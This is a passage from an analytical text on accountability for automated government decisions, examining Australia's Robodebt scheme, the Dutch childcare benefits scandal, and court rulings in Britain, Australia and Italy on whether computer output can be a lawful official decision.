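The alleged debt for the half when she did not work comes to A$5,200, or A$5,720 with a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. By the same reasoning, the government should have paid her A$300 in every fortnight she worked, but the process identified only fortnights in which the average exceeded her reported earnings.

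Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert who reported to the later inquiry, explained on the policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging works badly for people without standard full-time hours. Students are a clear example, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, Human Services seldom used averaging, and when it did, the recipient had often agreed that the result was accurate. Compliance officers examined the files and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, according to passages of the inquiry's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence people had already supplied.

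### Debts, refunds and two settlements

Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement, found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. In some cases it had taken the money without warning. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes how Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Some people who had received debt notices died by suicide. Officials sometimes reviewed the individual case after a death, but these deaths never led to a review of the scheme.

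Robodebt also failed in its aim of saving money. The government had expected it to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to InQueensland's (2023) report on the inquiry's findings. That is a loss of A$565 million before any compensation.

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. News reports valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and the compensation came to A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation, to settle an appeal by the same group. The increase was largely due to evidence the inquiry had uncovered in the meantime that senior officials had known of the legal problem. This evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that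 requires an official to have abused public power knowingly or recklessly.

### The legal advice and the people who saw it

That inquiry was a Royal Commission, an independent investigation with power to compel evidence, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. A new government set it up in August 2022, three months after winning an election, and it reported on 7 July 2023. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) begins its account of the scheme's origins with two officials in the compliance branch of Human Services, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton.

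In June 2014 a paper from their branch proposed averaging and said that the law was no obstacle. It cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. Neither man was a lawyer. Later that year, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated in this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also tested averaging in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

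Both departments had good reason to stop before a minister approved the scheme. On 16 January 2015, an official named Whitecross strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, against the proposal. She agreed at the inquiry that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". The Royal Commission thought she had probably told her superior, Finn Pratt, about the department's concerns. Pratt could not remember receiving Whitecross's advice, but after reading it in the witness box he called it excellent.

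Social Services then sent Human Services a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, passed them to Britton and another colleague with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Three days later, Social Services received a draft briefing from which Withnell had removed every mention of averaging and of any need to change the law, although the method stayed the same.

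Ryman and Britton told the Royal Commission that they had not known about the advice from Social Services. The Commission did not accept this, because Britton had received the list of objections and Ryman had drafted a reply to it. But the Commission could not conclude that either man had intended to mislead the Cabinet.

### What the Cabinet was told

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. He had made clear publicly and to senior officials that he wanted savings from the welfare budget. On 20 February 2015 he signed a briefing that authorised Human Services to develop the proposal. The briefing included advice that the proposal would need legislation, but the Royal Commission conceded that a reader could not easily see that averaging was the reason.

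Just over a month later, on 25 March, he took the proposal to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. The submission did not mention averaging, and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". It also no longer mentioned the need for legislation. The committee approved the scheme as a budget measure.

The Royal Commission found that Withnell had engaged in "deliberate conduct designed to mislead Cabinet". It also found that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services who had died before the inquiry began, knew the submission was misleading. It found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He knew that the proposal still involved averaging, and officials had told him a few weeks earlier that it needed legislation, but he did not ask why that warning had disappeared. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) also quotes a finding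 that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed and the scheme was lawful.

Morrison said he "rejected completely" the finding, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023). His defence has always been that the department never gave him its legal advice. That is a serious point, because ministers cannot research the law on every proposal. It is less convincing against the narrower criticism that he signed one paper saying the scheme needed legislation and then presented another that omitted this, because a minister can notice that difference without legal advice.

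### How officials kept the Ombudsman from finding out

By the end of 2016, newspapers were running many stories about people pursued for debts they did not owe. The federal Ombudsman opened his own inquiry in January 2017, which was the best chance anyone had to end the scheme early.

The Department of Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first response to the Ombudsman's request for legal advice. When it later provided that advice, it attached new advice from 2017 that supported income averaging. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. The department also falsely told the Ombudsman that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the earlier concerns, so that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

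In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it continued for another two and a half years. Ministers and officials could now cite his approval as well as the Cabinet's. The duty to explain did more harm than good here, because the officials' false explanation gave the scheme a respectable defence it had lacked.

Robodebt ended only after the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that aspects of its income averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

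### The answers of the later ministers

Three more ministers had a large part in defending Robodebt. Each had inherited a scheme that somebody else had approved.

Alan Tudge was Minister for Human Services when the complaints became public. He told the inquiry that he had assumed the scheme was lawful because it had been through Cabinet, where proposals receive a legal check. The officials who prepared the submission had defeated that check, so his reliance was misplaced, though perhaps understandable at first. The Royal Commission was more critical of how he acted on what he knew. It found that he knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. His office also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which a passage reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices calls "an abuse of that power". Tudge rejected the finding about his use of the media.

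Christian Porter, who followed Morrison at Social Services, received a milder rebuke. According to the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the Royal Commission found that he should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had on the scheme. If he had done so in early 2017, the officials would have had to produce the 2014 advice or lie to their minister.

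The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, who became responsible for the scheme in 2019, publicly quoted figures about the accuracy of the debts that he "knew could not be right". Robert had told the inquiry that he had personal misgivings but that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend government policy. The Commission replied that nothing compels ministers "to knowingly make false statements".

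According to the Goulburn Post, Robert welcomed the report and described himself as the minister who "worked hard to get the legal advice" and close the scheme. But Renée Leon, then the top official at Human Services, said he had at first dismissed her calls to end it.

Officials told their minister too little, and the minister did not ask. Later ministers relied on the Cabinet, which had relied on the officials. Some lied and others merely failed to check, but nearly all could point to someone else who had supposedly settled the legal question. They rarely blamed the computer, which had applied the rule as its designers intended.

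### Careers and disciplinary action

No minister resigned from office over Robodebt, as Dugdale did over Crichel Down and other British ministers did in later cases. Morrison became Treasurer in 2015 and Prime Minister in 2018, and in June 2020 he apologised in Parliament for the harm. Porter left Parliament in 2022, and Tudge and Robert left in the first half of 2023, before the report came out. Voters removed the government in 2022, but they were judging nine years in office, so it would be rash to attribute the defeat to one scheme.

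The person who most visibly lost a job was an official, Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services from the start of the scheme until 2017. When the report appeared, she held a well-paid advisory post at the Department of Defence. The government suspended her without pay, and she resigned later that month.

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, announced that its own inquiries had found that 12 current and former officials breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and Leon 13. The four officials still in the service received penalties short of dismissal. Those who had left, including Campbell and Leon, could receive no sanction beyond the finding itself.

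Leon's result looks odd next to Campbell's, because Leon was in charge when the department obtained the legal advice that ended the scheme. She replied that she had acted as quickly as she could to persuade a government attached to it. The number of breaches is evidently a poor measure of blame. The episode also shows how easily an official can escape this kind of discipline by retiring. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for the law to state clearly that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads.

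### The anti-corruption commission refuses, then investigates

Holmes also wrote a sealed chapter that referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the commission announced it would not investigate them. It said an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence and "would not add value in the public interest", according to The New Daily (2024).

Many people complained, and the inspector who supervises the anti-corruption commission looked into the decision. She found that its head, Paul Brereton, had mismanaged a conflict of interest over one of the six people referred. He had declared the conflict and left the formal decision to a deputy, but she still found "officer misconduct" arising from a mistake of law or fact. She recommended that someone else reconsider the decision. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, did so and decided in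 February 2025 that all six referrals deserved an investigation.

A different deputy, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation. She heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days, and published her conclusions on 11 March 2026 in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The government then released the sealed chapter, so the public could compare it with her report.

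| Person and post | Sealed chapter, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet submission omitted averaging and the legal problem, and helped to word it | Serious corrupt conduct: misled officials at Social Services in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
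| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; acted twice in 2017 to hide the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
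| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Findings raised the question whether he knew the submission was misleading or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

One allegation against Campbell was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a report on the scheme. Kilgour demanded PwC's records of any such instruction. The firm produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

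Even the finding against Withnell was narrower than before. Kilgour concluded that he had told two Social Services officials the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. But she was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because by then his colleagues might have persuaded him that no legislation was necessary.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. Kilgour did not accept that he should have realised the submission was misleading. In her view, he was entitled to rely on his department, and the departments had failed to tell him and other ministers that the law needed changing. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, took this as vindication. Holmes had rejected as untrue his testimony that officials had told him averaging was established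 practice, so he also cited Kilgour's evidence of a longstanding practice of averaging "as a last resort".

Morrison's statement claims somewhat too much. Kilgour had to decide whether he was corrupt, which depends on honesty and good faith, and an honest minister can still fail to ask an obvious question. The old practice also differed, because officers used averaging only after thoroughly examining the file. But Kilgour rejected the view that Morrison should have spotted the problem, and she had heard evidence that Holmes had not heard. Anyone who relies on the Royal Commission's criticism of Morrison now has to say why it is the better reading of the documents. The best reason is still that he had signed off a warning about legislation a month before that warning disappeared.

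Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial as a result of these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission would have considered referring both to prosecutors if it had enough admissible evidence. But it had compelled them to testify, and prosecutors cannot legally use that testimony against them. Wilson had admitted to Kilgour that she had probably left the 2014 advice out of the response to the Ombudsman. Kilgour thought that without this admission, a jury could reasonably doubt that she had.

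Explanation and punishment are both parts of accountability, and here they conflict. People will speak more freely to an inquiry if their answers cannot be used to convict them, and without such a rule the public might never have learned what Wilson did. But the rule also means that the fullest explanation may be useless for punishment. An inquiry into an AI system's decisions would face the same conflict whenever it questioned the officials who had configured the system.

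### The four questions applied to Robodebt

Nobody had the legal power to do what the scheme did. Human Services could recover genuine overpayments, but a debt based on averaging alone did not count as one, and only Parliament, not a minister or the Cabinet, could change that. The same conclusion follows from the Albanian Constitutional Court's principle that a tool cannot create public powers. The error was also unusually easy to prove because the rule was simple division.

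The ministers had to explain the scheme to Parliament, and their departments had to explain it to the Ombudsman. In 2017 neither the ministers nor the departments gave a full account. That came from an inquiry that could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The inquiry was held because the opposition had won an election and had strong political reasons to investigate.

Taxpayers funded the refunds, the compensation and, according to InQueensland, the former ministers' legal costs at the inquiry. The state could pay without first identifying the guilty official, which is why the refunds began in 2020, before the findings of corruption in 2026.

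Some officials received disciplinary penalties and two were publicly found to have engaged in serious corruption, but no one has been taken to court. The Attorney-General told Parliament in March 2026 that all the investigations arising from the Royal Commission were finished. The Point (2026) reported the Greens' complaint that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free". De Somerville, who had lost the equivalent of six months' wages from her account, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

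## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a cabinet resigns

No Australian minister resigned over Robodebt, but the whole Dutch cabinet resigned over a similar affair. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013, a self-learning algorithm helped choose which claims officials checked. It discriminated against foreigners, but it picked out relatively few claims. A harsh repayment rule and the methods of human investigators probably caused much more of the harm, although people often call the affair an algorithm scandal.

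### The all-or-nothing rule

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the bill, and parents pay the rest. The state pays in advance based on an estimate and settles the account later. A 2005 law required parents to be able to show that they had paid their share. The tax authority interpreted this to mean that parents who could not account for their full share had no right to any benefit for that year.

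Suppose a mother has a childcare bill of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the remaining €2,000 herself but can prove payment of only €1,500. The authority would reclaim the entire €10,000, although she could show that €11,500 had gone to the nursery. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed about €417.

The country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, accepted the strict reading for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the authority could take proportionality into account. The harm from this rule didn't depend on a computer, since an official working with pen and paper would have reached the same €10,000. The rule also made every other fault in the system more harmful, because a single missing receipt could cost a family a year's benefit. The authority then accused many parents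 of intent or gross negligence and refused them affordable payment plans.

### The fraud teams

Politicians demanded a tougher approach in 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs that had defrauded the benefits system. The tax authority set up a team to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. It tended to treat an agency's customers as suspects too. In the best-known case, officials stopped the benefits of some 300 parents in 2014 because the parents had used an agency in Eindhoven.

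The signs the compensation scheme now looks for give a good idea of how officials worked. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), lists five of them: officials stopped payments without looking at the individual case, demanded far too many documents, ran "zero tolerance" investigations, did not ask for a missing document, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

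They also searched by nationality. In 2014, after a report of possible fraud, they pulled the records of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,074 people who had claimed childcare benefit. A similar search for Bulgarians found 363. The lists included people who also had Dutch nationality.

### What the risk model did

The details of these searches come from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance. It also describes the risk model, which each month scored all new applications and changes for the likelihood of an error, using dozens of indicators such as the number of children. An employee checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand, so the model did not stop anyone's benefit by itself.

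From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. A Polish nurse living legally in Utrecht was as entitled to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, but she could get a higher score for an otherwise identical application. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch if either nationality was Dutch, so in this respect it discriminated less than the officials' own searches.

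The tax authority needed some information about nationality, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the indicator did not measure lawful residence. The regulator pointed out that the model could have used that instead, which would have put the nurse and her neighbour in the same category.

At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 8,400 to employees between 2013 and 2019. The state has recognised more than five times as many victims. Most of them must have come to the authority's attention in some other way, unless the monthly number was once much higher. Nobody has established how many of those selected were chosen because of their nationality. An official who knows that a file is among the month's riskiest will probably read it with more suspicion, so the model may have done harm beyond selecting files. Even a perfectly fair model would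 have left the all-or-nothing rule and the fraud teams in place.

The €2.75 million fine included €750,000 for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities unnecessarily, €1 million for the model's nationality indicator, and €1 million for the human searches by nationality. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, emphasised the algorithm, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, but the fine for the human searches was just as large.

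The regulator also took into account that the tax authority had misled it. In July 2017 the authority's director-general said it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong, and the authority corrected them only in April 2019. Australian officials also misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt in 2017.

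In 2022 the regulator imposed a further €3.7 million fine over a separate register of suspected fraud, which held data on at least 244,273 people. Checks on the tax authority's software continue. In August 2025 the regulator asked the authority for a plan to test its selection tools against EU rules on automated decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

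### The inquiry and the resignation

Journalists and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, exposed the affair. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019 over his handling of it. A parliamentary committee then questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative judges who had upheld the strict reading of it.

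Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, before the lower house had debated the report.

| Politician | Part in the affair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Menno Snel | Junior finance minister, 2017–2019 | Resigned in December 2019 |
| Lodewijk Asscher | Social affairs minister, 2012–2017 | Gave up the Labour Party leadership the day before the cabinet fell |
| Eric Wiebes | Junior finance minister, 2014–2017 | Left his post as economics minister at once, and then left politics |
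| Wopke Hoekstra | Finance minister from 2017 | Became foreign minister in the next cabinet and later a European Commissioner |
| Mark Rutte | Prime Minister from 2010 | Led the next cabinet and became Secretary General of NATO in 2024 |

### Did the resignation hold anyone to account?

On a sceptical view, the cabinet gave up only two months of its term, because an election was due in March. In practice it lost even less, since a Dutch cabinet that has resigned stays on as a caretaker until a new one is ready. Rutte's party won the election with one seat more than before. He remained Prime Minister during the long coalition talks and formed a new government with the same three partners in January 2022, a year after resigning. Wim Kok's cabinet had also resigned shortly before an election, in 2002, over the massacre at Srebrenica, but Kok was leaving politics anyway.

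Rutte's defenders have a better case than this suggests. Parliament had investigated, questioned him and published a damning report, and the cabinet accepted that it had to resign. Resigning did not bar him from standing again, and it would be odd if it had, since in a democracy voters decide who may return. The report was available to them when they voted. Three of the five politicians in the table also lost a post they wanted to keep, or at least left it early.

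This was accountability by Bovens's definition, because there was an explanation, a judgement and a consequence. But the consequence was weak for the prime minister, and the election was a poor test of what voters thought about childcare benefit because the pandemic dominated the campaign. A collective resignation also treats every minister alike, whether they ran the benefits system or the defence ministry, and leaves voters to work out who was to blame.

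In April 2021 the new parliament censured Rutte for wrongly denying that he had discussed a post for Omtzigt during the coalition talks, but a motion of no confidence failed. Later that month the government published cabinet minutes from 2019, which showed ministers complaining about critical questions from their own parties' MPs and discussing how much to tell parliament about the affair.

### Why nobody stood trial

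In May 2020 the finance ministry itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors over two possible offences. These were discrimination in the exercise of a profession and a form of extortion in which an official knowingly demands money that a person does not owe. In January 2021, eight days before the cabinet resigned, the prosecutors announced they would not open a criminal investigation.

Extortion was hard to prove because the officials would have had to know that the money they demanded was not owed. The highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing rule, so an official who demanded the full €10,000 could say that it was legally due. The prosecutors did not find enough evidence to suspect individual officials of either offence.

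The tax authority itself could not be criminally prosecuted because it is part of the Dutch State, which has complete immunity. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1994 in a case about pollution at the Volkel air base. It reasoned that the State acts in the public interest and that ministers answer to parliament for what it does. The immunity also protects officials from prosecution for directing the State's conduct. Municipalities have narrower protection. In 2015 the Senate rejected a bill that would have abolished these immunities.

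Some parents filed complaints against five current and former ministers. But only the government or the lower house can order the prosecution of a minister for an offence in office, and neither did so.

A respectable argument for the State's immunity is that taxpayers would pay any fine and a ministry cannot be imprisoned. The argument is weaker for the officials in charge, who could be punished as individuals. It also depends on parliament adequately replacing a criminal court. In this affair, parliament had helped to cause the problem, and the cabinet it was supposed to control returned to office within a year.

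Later inquiries blamed more institutions but led to no trials. In 2021 the administrative judges at the Council of State acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long. A larger parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024 that the legislature, the government and the courts had all failed, and warned that it could happen again. That verdict is plausible, but it makes individual responsibility even harder to establish, because each institution had relied on another.

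### What the repairs have cost

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average award was about €40,400, and roughly three in five victims got only the minimum. The state had also paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each.

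The total budget to 2028 was €11.3 billion. Basic awards to parents account for less than a sixth of that. The rest covers further damages, debts, payments to relatives, practical help and the organisation that runs the scheme. That organisation had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

The number of recognised victims is an unreliable count of the people the authority wronged. The news site NL Times (2026), in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated*, summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being real victims. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly ignored letters. Some qualified as victims under the compensation scheme because the authority could not show that it had sent any letters. Government auditors have since concluded that the authority's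 database of letters was reliable after all.

Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of the scheme, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She said the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. That is true, but it does not show that NRC's figure is too high. She has refused to reassess the cases because parents were promised they could keep the money. This is fair to the parents, but it means nobody will know the right number. The scheme has also made the opposite error. Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Senate, lists 14,805 parents whom the scheme first rejected and later recognised.

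Parents whose losses exceed the basic award can claim more, but these claims are badly delayed. By 1 June 2026 over 20,000 parents had applied, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. It has moved claims away from the committee that used to assess them, which would have needed another ten to twenty years, and now aims to finish by the end of 2027. But in September one of the two main replacement routes was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

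Some families have gone to court instead. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. Eight days later Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about the judgment. If other courts follow the judgment, the State may have to compensate children beyond the payments of up to €10,000 each.

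### The four questions in the Dutch case

The legality of the Dutch authority's actions is harder to judge than in Robodebt, where no law allowed the debts. The authority had the power to reclaim benefits, and the highest court had endorsed how it used that power, so a parent who sued in 2015 could lose even though her treatment was unjust. Only the use of nationality data clearly lacked a legal basis.

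Ministers had to explain the decisions to parliament, and the tax authority had to explain them to each parent. Both did so badly. When parents asked for their files in 2019, some received page after page of blacked-out text. In 2017 an official, Sandra Palmen, had clearly advised her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. She now runs the compensation scheme.

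The State has to put things right and has the money to do so, but it is slow. Parents can ask a court to make it pay a penalty for each day a decision is late. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive, and Palmen conceded that the system had not complied with the law. The penalties cost the department money but did not give it more lawyers or case workers.

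As for sanctions, some politicians lost their posts, but the most powerful one soon regained his. The regulator imposed two fines totalling €6.45 million. It addressed them to the Minister of Finance as an officeholder, so Hoekstra paid nothing himself and the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

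## Can a machine's output be an official decision?

In the Dutch affair, the risk model only picked out claims, and an employee then looked at each one. When a computer takes the last step, it is less clear whether anyone has legally made a decision. By default in public law, a power belongs to the person named in the statute, who must use it personally or delegate it lawfully. A program is not that person, and without special legislation it is not a lawful delegate either. Courts and parliaments have dealt with this in different ways, and a citizen's position depends on which approach applies.

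### Acting in the minister's name

In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that a decision by a responsible official counted as the minister's own. The Ministry of Works had requisitioned a food company's factory during the Second World War. A civil servant had signed the notice, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". The minister had to answer to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for the choice of official if that person was too junior for the task.

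This Carltona principle differs from delegation. The Albanian finance minister needed a written order to transfer his powers over tenders to one of his directors. Under Carltona, no order is needed, because the power stays with the minister and the official uses it in the minister's name. Some powers are too serious for an official to use in this way. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order detaining him.

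There is a decent argument for letting software take the official's place. Lord Greene relied on the volume of work, and a welfare department today has far more than a wartime ministry did. A minister can also answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, much as for choosing an unsuitable official. But the principle assumes that somebody in the department has considered the case on the minister's behalf. An official can notice that a claim is unusual, ask a superior about it and later explain what happened. If nobody has looked at the case, it is hard to say whose consideration the law should attribute to the minister.

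The British Parliament addressed this question in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State. Parliament would hardly have needed these words if Carltona already covered computers. The words also require a human official to be responsible for each computer's operation.

Carltona would not give legal effect to Diella's title, because an official can borrow a minister's power only if the minister has some.

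### The tax office letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, a businessman who had fallen behind with his tax returns, owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million in November 2014. About A$335,000 of this was interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive in full. The law gave the power to waive interest to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An official in Hobart, Ian Celantano, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. These facts come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on Pintarich's appeal, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

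Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office continued to consider the interest.

On 8 December the office sent a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax itself, so the letter appeared to waive nearly all the interest. Celantano had typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters and had not read the result before it went out. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let him change the text or the interest calculation.

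The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid in full and on time. In May 2015 the office refused to waive the earlier interest and demanded another A$344,604.90 within 14 days. It later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

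All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured him. Two, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still dismissed his appeal. In their view, a decision to waive interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he could waive so much, because he mistakenly believed his limit was A$75,000.

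AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took this test from a refugee case. In that case, a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether his decision had become final. The majority acknowledged the difference but thought the test described decisions in general. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but replied that the situation was unusual and that an agency would normally need evidence to disown a letter in this way.

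Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was dealing with Pintarich's request and meant to send a letter. If he had dictated one, received it back with a mistake and signed it unread, nobody would doubt it was a decision. Kerr observed that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judges intended. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

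The best argument for the majority's view is that a misprint should not cost the public hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the tax office could have tried to protect itself another way, by arguing that the letter was a decision with a legal defect so serious that the office was free to decide again. It chose not to, and Kerr said the court could not rule in its favour on that ground. That argument would have required the office to identify a legal error in its own conduct, whereas the majority's test only required it to show what Celantano had or had not been thinking, which Pintarich could not have known.

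Pintarich lost even though he had relied on the letter. At the hearing the judges asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had acted on. He did, but they held that it was too late to raise these points on appeal, and ordered him to pay the office's costs. The office's one fair reply to his complaint was that account statements sent between the letter and his payment still showed the interest as owing. The bank was in a worse position, and Kerr noted that it might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

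The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A Tax Institute commentary (2018) complained that the legal niceties were no practical help in running a modern tax system. A senior tax official called the office's refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", and a later article in the *eJournal of Tax Research* was titled *'It is a bad look'* after the remark.

The majority's test has awkward consequences as automation increases. If nobody considers a case, there may be no decision unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency could then disown a favourable letter, and a citizen could argue that an unfavourable one had no legal force. The citizen's argument is of limited use, because most people who receive an official demand pay it.

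### Italy's conditions for algorithmic decisions

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was more willing to accept automation but demanded more of the government that used it. After a 2015 law authorised the hiring of many teachers, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign postings across the country. The algorithm sent some teachers to provinces far from home even though the provinces they had asked for had vacancies, and the ministry could not tell them why.

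In April 2019, the Council of State held in judgment no. 2270 on the recruitment programme that people must be able to know the rule an algorithm applies (Desantis, 2019, *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*). It developed the conditions for using algorithms in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019). In that case, a lower court had annulled the postings partly on the ground that the ministry had left the work to an unknown algorithm without any real administrative activity. The Council of State agreed with the result but found this objection too broad. It regarded the algorithm as a tool within an administrative procedure, and thought governments should generally use such tools for large numbers of standard cases. It also allowed their use where the law gives officials discretion.

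The conditions are:

- People must be able to learn that an algorithm is involved and how it works, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it follows. The authority must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.
- The decision must belong to the body to which the law gives the power, and that body must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful.
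- A human being must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate, and the authority must correct data that would make it do so.

The court also held that a firm supplying software for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it, so the ministry could not invoke the firm's confidentiality. Italian law normally requires an authority to name an official as responsible for each procedure, and the judges remarked that this obviously could not be a machine unless a law expressly said so.

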